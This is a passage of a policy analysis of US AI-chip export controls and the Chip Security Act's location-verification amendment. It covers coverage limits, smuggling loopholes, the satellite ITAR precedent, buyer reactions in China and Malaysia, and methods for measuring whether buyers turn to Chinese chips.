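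| Subject | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes named | 3A090, 4A090, 3A001.z, 4A003.z | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related .z classes |
| Similar products | Successor or similar classes | "Functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" |
| Data-centre limit | None | Only products "designed or marketed" for data centres |
| Ordinary processors | No exclusion | Excluded |
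| Network-switch chips | No exclusion | Excluded if they mainly route traffic |
| Chips in the United States | No mention, but the duty arises only on export | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to cover them |
| Where a chip must not be | Anywhere except the place on its licence | An arms-embargoed country, or another that Commerce names |

The data-centre limit probably exempts the most buyers. US controls don't cover most gaming cards, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 is fast enough to fall under 3A090. The 2025 bill would have required location verification for every exported RTX 4090, including those in home PCs. Excluding ordinary processors matters more for the future, because makers keep adding AI circuits to them. Without that exclusion, the rule could one day affect almost anyone who buys a server.

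The amendment's list still includes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, because class 3A090 covers it. But a memory stack sold on its own can't sign a reply to a location check. BIS left this memory out of its November rule on remote access, according to Morrison Foerster, and Commerce should do the same here.

The exemption for chips in the United States keeps American hospitals, universities and agencies out of the scheme, but it leaves smugglers a route. Someone can buy servers in Texas and ship them to China without applying for an export licence. Those chips would not be enrolled in the check, so no landmark server would be monitoring their replies.

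"Destinations of concern" are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Buyers can look up this list, which the State Department keeps for reasons unrelated to chips. Some of its entries suit a chip rule poorly. For example, Haiti is on the list, so a data centre in Santo Domingo, about 190 km from the Haitian border, would have to answer a local landmark server within 1.9 milliseconds to prove that its chips hadn't gone to Haiti. BIS's chip rules name Macau separately from the embargoed countries, so Commerce should add Macau by name to avoid doubt.

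### A promise that buyers can read

A narrow rule gives fewer buyers a reason to object, and the buyers it does cover can more easily explain it and hold the government to it. A procurement officer can tell a board that the United States checks only whether AI data-centre chips have gone to an embargoed country. It would be much harder to explain a rule that covered any advanced chip and let officials decide later what to ask about it.

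The promise is less fixed than it sounds, because BIS can change the Act's coverage without a vote in Congress by changing how fast a chip must be to fall in class 3A090. Commerce must also "routinely modify" the definition, though only to keep it to data-centre products. It can also add any country to the destinations of concern.

Commerce could reassure buyers by applying each change only to chips exported after it. The amendment already does this for the stronger mechanisms that may follow in later years. A neocloud that bought 4,000 chips in 2028 would then know that a wider definition in 2030 couldn't add duties to those chips. BIS would lose some flexibility, but the chips it worries about most are usually the newest.

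### Moving to chips outside the rule

Smugglers could switch to the chips that a rule excludes. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 and an RTX 4090, a gaming card, about 5,300. The RTX 4090 cost $1,599 at launch, against about $25,000 for the H100, so it offers roughly five times as much TPP per dollar.

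Smugglers seek H100s for more than raw speed. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, compared with 24 GB on an RTX 4090, and it exchanges data with other cards much faster. Gaming cards can run smaller AI models well, but they are poorly suited to training large ones. Smugglers who switched to gaming cards would therefore cancel only part of the rule's effect. For example, if half of the smugglers deterred by the check spent the same money on gaming cards, and those cards were 40% as useful to them, the rule would keep 80% of its effect.

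Limiting the amendment to items "designed or marketed" for data centres is a bigger weakness, because coverage then depends on what the maker intends and says. Nvidia sells its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card in server and workstation editions with the same chip and 96 GB of memory. The amendment clearly covers the server edition but arguably not the workstation edition. The clause on "functionally equivalent" items wouldn't help, because the amendment separately excludes anything not designed or marketed for data centres. A maker that wanted to spare its customers the check could sell more workstation cards and ask few questions about where they went.

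The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already dealt with a similar problem at chip factories. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) covers companies that make and package chips for other firms. These companies must presume that certain advanced chips belong in the strictest class and are meant for data centres, unless they can show otherwise.

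ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes one way to rebut that presumption. The chip must have no high-bandwidth memory and fewer than 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029. An H100 would fail because it has 80 billion transistors. The RTX PRO 6000 doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, but it would also fail because it has about 92 billion transistors.

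Commerce could borrow this approach and presume that any chip in the named classes is a data-centre product. The maker would have to prove otherwise from the design, for example by showing that the card has little memory or can't work in large groups.

A drawback of measurable limits is that designers build chips to fall just below them. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links to other chips, and BIS rewrote the limits a year later. Still, getting below a limit means reducing a chip's performance, which relabelling it would not require.

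### Every country or only the risky ones

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have created a tiered licensing system for advanced chips in every country, with exceptions for favoured buyers. Industry and allied governments protested, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework. This suggests that another worldwide licensing rule would meet resistance. A worldwide location check should meet less, because it runs after delivery, while licensing can hold up a shipment for months.

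The November 2026 rule formally removed the framework and took a narrower approach. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It added them to the groups of countries, covering much of the Middle East, to which exports already needed a licence. The exception for American-owned buyers applies only if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

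BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. This gives a country outside the five a reason to police its resellers. Buyers there can also see that the list may grow.

The second half of the rule applies everywhere. It covers chips for data centres that rent "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, or to customers based in Macau or any other arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, worth roughly $19 million. A neocloud with 4,000 H100s could rent almost a fifth of them to Chinese companies without needing a licence under this control. Data centres networked to work as one count as one, so splitting a customer's work between two linked sites wouldn't avoid the limit.

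Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

Rudometkin, the server seller who worried about "vilifying an entire region", carries weight as a critic of the country list because he supports its purpose. He told Martin that "additional safeguards are good to weed out the bad players". But a country list applies equally to his vetted customers and to a shell company in the same city. The American exemption makes this harder to accept, because a competitor across the road may not need a licence simply because its headquarters are in Seattle.

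Checking only a short list of countries concentrates effort, but diverters can move elsewhere. Suppose 50 of 1,000 foreign data centres divert chips, and 40 of those 50 are among 300 sites in the listed countries. Checking only those 300 would reach 80% of the diverters and leave the other 700 sites untouched. If 20 of the 40 then moved to Manila or another unlisted place, the checks would reach only 40%. A shell company can move in weeks, much faster than BIS can write a new rule.

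Different parts of the government also classify countries differently. An amendment by Rep. Brian Mast, offered to the same defence bill as Huizenga's, defines an "allied country" as any in BIS's Country Group A as it stood on 1 January 2026. Singapore and Brazil are in that group, although the November rule treats them as diversion risks. One advantage of the fixed date for buyers is that BIS couldn't remove an ally from the definition just by editing its own list.

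The better rule would apply a light check to data-centre chips in every foreign country and add heavier duties depending mostly on the buyer. A worldwide check would still apply if smugglers moved to Manila. It would also avoid singling out any region and put little burden on an established buyer in Norway. Inspections and staged deliveries could then focus on new customers, unexplained resales and sites that stop responding. If BIS does single out a country, it should publish its reasons and a date for reviewing them, so that honest companies there can see how the country could come off the list.

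### The satellite precedent

Commercial satellites show how broad controls can affect a high-technology export. In the mid-1990s, two American companies allegedly helped China work out why its rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that put commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons. Licensing moved to the department on 15 March 1999, according to TerraDaily. The controls covered components as well as whole satellites and applied to sales to allies.

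In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, built without the American parts that would bring them under the rules. Thales Alenia Space, which took over the business, was building one for the Indonesian operator Indosat so that a Chinese rocket could launch it, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). An executive at the satellite supplier Com Dev told the magazine that his firm had reduced its "dependence on the U.S. supply chain" and called licensing delays unacceptable.

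Some customers also switched suppliers. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that in 2003 the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium for a satellite after tiring of the paperwork. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

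There is still dispute over how much of the American decline the controls caused. The main sceptic is Hoffner (2020), whose *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* compares later figures with those from a 2007 study by the Air Force and BIS.

| Source | US share before the change | US share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% |
| TerraDaily | 75% on average over ten years | 45% in 2000 |
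| Air Force and BIS study | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Hoffner | – | 69% in 2013, still under ITAR |

These shares are based on few satellites. In the study that TerraDaily reports, California's manufacturers announced 13 orders in 2000 and their European competitors announced 16. California's share was therefore 45%, the same as the national share in the study, but it would have been 55% if three of the European orders had gone to California instead. The revenue figures also lag behind orders, because the industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, typically two or three years after the contract. Much of the fall in revenue around 2000 therefore came from contracts that buyers signed before the controls changed.

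Hoffner points out that the telecoms bust of the early 2000s hit American companies especially hard, and that the American share recovered before Congress loosened any controls. Other governments also helped their own manufacturers. An industry source told Issue Number One that French loan guarantees were a primary reason Iridium chose Thales Alenia over Lockheed Martin for its next network.

Hoffner's argument that ITAR-free satellites had almost disappeared by 2013 is weaker. SpaceNews reports that Thales Alenia gave up the product line because the State Department was trying to bring "every satellite nut and bolt" under its rules. American pressure on the supply of parts ended the line, so its disappearance is poor evidence of whether customers wanted it.

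Estimates of lost sales vary just as widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $1.9 billion a year. Companies in the 2007 study reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $0.6 billion a year.

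The Space Review estimates a loss of $2.5–6.0 billion from 1999 to about 2005, but $1.5–3.0 billion of that came from Chinese operators, whose business the rules were meant to restrict. The remaining $1–3 billion came from buyers the United States did not want to lose, so it is more relevant to this dispute.

American companies probably lost some orders from friendly buyers because of the controls, but the controls don't explain most of the fall in market share. The loss was also temporary. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, called it "market share that is permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), but two years later the American share was higher than before the change.

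The eventual remedy resembles Huizenga's amendment. Congress made it easier to export satellites to allies but kept the restriction it cared about most, the ban on sales to China. Most commercial communications satellites moved to BIS's less restrictive list on 10 November 2014, according to *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites*.

The comparison with chips is limited because satellite buyers could turn to two large European manufacturers, whereas few chip suppliers can match Nvidia. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes from the satellite case that export controls work better when production is concentrated in a few places and become less effective as a technology spreads. American chip rules may therefore drive away few buyers at first and more later.

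Buyers who left American satellite makers complained mostly about delay and rarely about surveillance. November's licence requirement is much closer to the satellite controls than a location check is, because it can also delay purchases. A Malaysian neocloud that waits four months for a licence has the same complaint as Arabsat, even if nobody ever checks its chips.

### How much a check should report

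The amount of data a rule demands is also part of its scope. The same chip could report four kinds of information:

| Data | What BIS can learn | What it misses | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on country | Whether the chip has left the permitted area | Illegal sales within the area | Almost nothing |
| Distance bound | The chip is within a given distance of a server | The same, with better coverage near borders | The rough area |
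| Exact site | Which building holds the chip | Who uses it | The location of sensitive sites |
| Workload | What the chip computes, or how much | Where it is, unless it also reports that | Trade secrets and customers' trust |

A tighter distance bound reveals more about a chip's location. The 20-millisecond limit that suits Singapore places a chip within a circle of about 12.6 million square kilometres. A 2-millisecond limit shrinks that to about 126,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Greece. The verifier should therefore require replies only as fast as it needs to rule out the nearest embargoed country.

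The country a chip is in has to be compared with the licence to tell whether the chip is there legally. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered some exports to China case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026), so a chip in Shenzhen may be legal. BIS also requires a licence for companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, which means a chip in Kuala Lumpur may be there illegally. More precise location data wouldn't reveal that breach. A duty to report each resale would help more, and would disclose a single event instead of a continuous record.

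Huizenga's amendment doesn't define "location" for the record of chips that Commerce may keep, so Commerce could list only the country each chip is in. If that record leaked, an attacker would learn that a company in Malaysia owned chips, but not which building they were in.

A neocloud can check the 12 million TPP threshold without inspecting workloads. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s, its share is about 7.9 million TPP, which the neocloud can show from the contract and the number of chips it has assigned. November's rule still makes workload data more tempting to collect, because it depends on who uses a data centre and for what.

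BIS exempts recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for customers, from its remote-access limit. Training a recommender can look much like training a chatbot from outside, so BIS might want evidence of what the chips are doing. The customer claiming the exemption should supply that evidence from its own records, without involving the data centre's other customers.

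## What is known about whether buyers leave

The foreign customers who turned away from American satellites complained mostly about delay. Chip buyers' objections are harder to identify because several things have changed for them at once. A company that stops buying Nvidia's chips may do so because it dislikes a location check, or because it found a cheaper supplier, failed to get a licence or lost the tenant it was buying for. To find out whether the check drives buyers away, a researcher would have to compare buyers who face it with similar buyers who don't.

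Both sides of the debate over the Chip Security Act have argued mainly from comparisons to cases such as the F-35 and the Clipper chip, and from statements by companies with something to sell. Neither appears to have measured how buyers respond to a particular feature. The most direct evidence comes from a dispute in China in 2025 and a few weeks of reactions in Southeast Asia.

### China and the H20

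In April 2025, the US government stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, by requiring a licence. In July, it said it would grant licences. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors.

Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. No American law required such features at the time, but Transformer suggests that the Chip Security Act, then still a bill, had fuelled the officials' concerns.

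Nvidia told investors that its H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025, before the licence requirement took effect, to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders never came, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Parameter's *Can new tracking software end the 160 million smuggling crisis*, an article on an investor website, reports that Chinese officials blocked domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after security reviews.

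These figures can't show how much the fear of tracking mattered. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, and Transformer describes reported efforts to triple the country's AI chip production within a year. The licence requirement had also just shown Chinese customers that Washington could cut off their supply. And if officials told companies not to buy, the lost orders reflect the government's preferences and are weak evidence of what the companies would have chosen.

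Private buyers seem to have been less worried, since some Chinese users paid smugglers a large premium for Nvidia's chips. But no compulsory check applied to those chips, and their owners could keep them offline, so these purchases don't show whether an honest buyer would accept a check.

### Southeast Asia in November 2026

Lenders reacted to November's licence rule before BIS issued it. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that three days before the rule was issued, banking executives said about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled.

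Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Malaysia, later said that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He expected funding trouble for projects that depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) also quotes an unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project, who thought that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen" because, the manager said, operators had reserved about half of it for Chinese clients.

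Both men were describing the loss of Chinese tenants. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, a share that could be as high as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. A data centre that loses such a tenant needs fewer chips from any supplier, so its smaller order is not evidence of how its operator views a location check.

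Supply may have changed too. An unnamed industry insider said on 28 November that Nvidia had told partners including Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily suspend server shipments to those four countries, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). If the insider is right, the region's imports will fall even if every customer still wants the chips.

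Malaysia's government has been fairly cooperative. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the rule, and that it would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also planned to ask Washington to clarify the licensing terms. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) similarly reports that companies need guidance and support.

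On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia couldn't enforce the rules without proper records of who was buying chips. Malaysia had therefore asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). A government that wants this list is unlikely to object to record-keeping in principle, though the companies on it might. The request is also consistent with giving the buyer's government a role in running the checks.

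Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more guarded on the same day, saying Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies send the chips they make there only to the United States, but would reject similar limits on Chinese and other investors. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. His remarks concerned manufacturing and investment, so they don't settle whether Malaysia would accept location checks, but they show why a government may accept American terms it dislikes.

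Buyers have had less time to react to Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia made compulsory for foreign neoclouds only on 30 November. Rudometkin told Martin the same day that he would be willing to adopt it if that helped with approvals, which suggests that delay worries him more than monitoring. But he sells servers for an American company. His customers would be the ones using the tool, and nobody has promised them faster approval.

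Some buyers adopted the tool while it was optional, but they may have wanted it for the health monitoring. Nvidia's total of 100,000 chips also doesn't separate foreign neoclouds from American customers.

Reactions in Malaysia are also a poor guide to reactions in Europe or the Gulf. A Norwegian neocloud, for example, doesn't need a licence, so the tool can't help it get one.

### Malaysia's interest in Huawei

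The closest thing to a public case of a buyer turning to a Chinese supplier began before the licence rule and the compulsory tool. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), which carried the report, says the project is meant to give the country more control over its data.

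If Malaysia bought Huawei's AI chips, it would be the first foreign government known to have openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). It had not signed anything, and nobody knew how many chips it would buy.

Malaysia's wish to control national data could include a fear of American interference. But *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report, cites one person familiar with the government's discussions who said the government saw the decision as purely commercial. If Malaysia signs with Huawei in 2027, opponents of the Chip Security Act may blame American conditions. Those conditions might have tipped the decision, but they can't explain Malaysia's initial interest.

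### What a departing buyer could get

A buyer who wants to avoid the checks has several options in late 2026, and all of them have drawbacks.

| Option | What the buyer avoids | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another American designer | Nvidia's own tool | A check required by US law would still apply |
| Huawei's Ascend 910C | American checks on the chip | Washington says using it may break US rules |
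| Huawei's newer Ascend 950 line | American checks on the chip | Limited production |
| Cambricon's Siyuan 590 | American checks on the chip | Much slower than an H100, and Chinese factory capacity is scarce |
| Renting from an American cloud company | Owning and accounting for chips | Dependence on an American landlord |

Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and the Siyuan 590 perform 55–75% below the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. The gap with Nvidia's Blackwell chips is wider. A buyer would need roughly 8,900 to 16,000 of the Chinese chips to replace 4,000 H100s, even if linking so many together wasted no computing power. If an H100 costs $25,000, the Chinese chips would have to cost no more than about $6,250–11,250 each to match it on hardware cost. They would also need more space and probably more electricity.

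The buyer might also struggle to get enough Chinese AI chips. These compete with phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Chinese internet companies also want them, and an insider told Yicai Global that these companies will keep building with domestic servers next year even if that is slower and less profitable. Huawei is still trying to sell abroad. According to Syzov, it is competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and this led the Trump administration to work on a rival offer.

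Buyers who switch to a non-American supplier can still be subject to American law. The Trump administration warned in 2025 that using the Ascend 910C anywhere could violate US export rules. Stan notes that no government has yet tested this warning by openly defying it. A neocloud with American customers or lenders would probably be more cautious than a state project, because it has more to lose from American penalties.

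A buyer who switches also has to pay engineers to adapt programs written for CUDA and test them on the new chips. If the work takes 20 engineers a year at $150,000 each, it costs $3 million, or 3% of a $100 million order. Most of this is a one-time cost, so the buyer's next Huawei order would be easier, and a customer who has left may be slow to come back.

A neocloud that switches suppliers also has to persuade its tenants to move their software. Chinese tenants may already have code that runs on Huawei's chips, but they rent in Southeast Asia largely to use American chips. A neocloud that replaced its Nvidia servers with Huawei's to keep these tenants could therefore lose them.

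These obstacles add to the advantage and switching cost on the left side of the buyer's rule. They probably keep most commercial buyers in place for now, but they could weaken within a few years. If a later Chinese chip reached 80% of an H100's performance, it could cost up to $20,000 and still match the H100 on hardware cost per unit of performance. The data-centre expert Chen Jingwei told Yicai Global that he expects some Southeast Asian operators to consider alternatives, including Chinese chips, although these still need time to mature. Larger exports of the Ascend 950 line would be an early sign that buyers had a real choice.

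### A survey that separates the features

Purchasing managers may say that they dislike surveillance, but this doesn't show what they would pay to avoid it. A choice survey asks them to pick between invented offers that differ in several ways at once, so a researcher can work out how much each feature matters. The offers could vary as follows:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Shutdown ability | None; the maker can stop the chip remotely |
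| Openness | Closed firmware; published signing program; all firmware published |
| Tester | The maker; an American laboratory; a laboratory in the buyer's country |
| Scope of the report | Country only; exact site; site and workload |
| Price | 10% below today's; the same; 10% above |
| Delivery | One month; three months; six months |

That makes 486 possible offers. Each manager might see ten screens, each showing two American offers and a Chinese chip with its price and performance. By a common rule of thumb, a design of this size needs at least 75 managers. A survey of 300 could give separate results for neoclouds, telecoms companies, banks and state buyers.

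The usual analysis gives each offer a score that rises with attractive features and falls with unattractive ones. When a manager compares one American chip with the Chinese one, the chance of choosing the American chip is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*))

where *D* is the American chip's lead in score. Suppose *D* is 1.5 and a shutdown function lowers it by 0.6. The chance falls from 82% to 71%. If the Chinese chip were better and the lead only 0.3, the same function would cut the chance from 57% to 43%, and most buyers would leave. The survey can also express the loss in money. If a 10% price rise lowers the score by 0.5, the shutdown function does as much harm as a 12% price rise, or $12 million on a $100 million order.

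The survey could also test Flynn's argument that a mandate sends a bad signal whatever the check does. Half of the managers, chosen at random, would read that US law requires the check, and the other half would read that it is the maker's own policy. Both groups would read the same technical description. If the first group chose the Chinese chip more often, the difference would measure the effect of the mandate itself.

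Managers lose nothing by exaggerating their objections in a survey, especially if they think Congress will read the results. Varying every feature at once makes exaggeration harder, because no question is about shutdowns alone. It would also help to have a sponsor with no stake in the Act and to check the predictions against what the same companies buy over the following year. Even so, the results would be less reliable for state projects, where a minister may overrule the purchasing manager.

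### Comparing orders before and after November

Actual orders would be stronger evidence. November's rule and Nvidia's new policy cover different buyers, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a licence from that of a location tool:

| Buyer | Needs an export licence | Must use Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian neocloud | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| Norwegian neocloud | No | Yes |
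| Norwegian bank | No | No |

Comparing Malaysian banks with Norwegian banks would show the effect of the licence. Comparing Norwegian neoclouds with Norwegian banks would show the effect of the tool:

effect of the tool = change in neoclouds' orders − change in banks' orders

If the neoclouds' orders fell by 5% while the banks' rose by 5%, the estimated effect would be a loss of 10 percentage points. Norway alone has too few buyers for this estimate, so a researcher would have to pool many countries that need no licence. American-owned data centres in Malaysia offer another comparison, because they are exempt from the licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

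The method assumes that both groups' orders would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Events that affect everyone equally, such as Huang's brief resignation in November, should cancel out. The loss of Chinese tenants would not cancel out, because it affects neoclouds much more than banks. Nvidia is also applying the remote-access rules worldwide, so the comparison should leave out neoclouds that rent to Chinese companies. Nvidia hasn't said when its tool requirement starts, so a researcher would have to find out when each customer learned of it.

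The licence comparison also has a timing problem. Lenders were already holding back by 13 November, so orders from early November may reflect fear of the rule. The year to September 2026 would be a safer "before" period. Researchers should also count signed orders and cancellations, because Nvidia's reported suspension would reduce deliveries to Malaysia even if no customer decided to leave.

A count of chip purchases must include other suppliers' chips to show whether buyers have switched. A neocloud that buys 1,000 fewer Nvidia chips and nothing else may have lost a tenant or decided to wait, but it has switched if it also buys 2,500 Huawei chips.

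Nvidia has most of the order data but little reason to publish it, and Malaysia lacks the customer records. Outsiders could start with the signs Garcia Herrero recommends watching, including Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and the price of renting AI chips. Imports and rental prices are most useful together. If imports fall while rental prices rise, chips are probably scarce, but if both fall, the tenants have probably left.

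Commerce is better placed to do the full comparison because the Act would require it to compare foreign and American chips every year, and it could ask Nvidia for the figures. If the Act becomes law this month, Commerce would have to propose regulations by about late September 2027. A choice survey could be ready well before then. Order data would take longer because a few large purchases can distort any single quarter, so a full year of data is needed. That should be available shortly before the final rule is due at the end of 2027.
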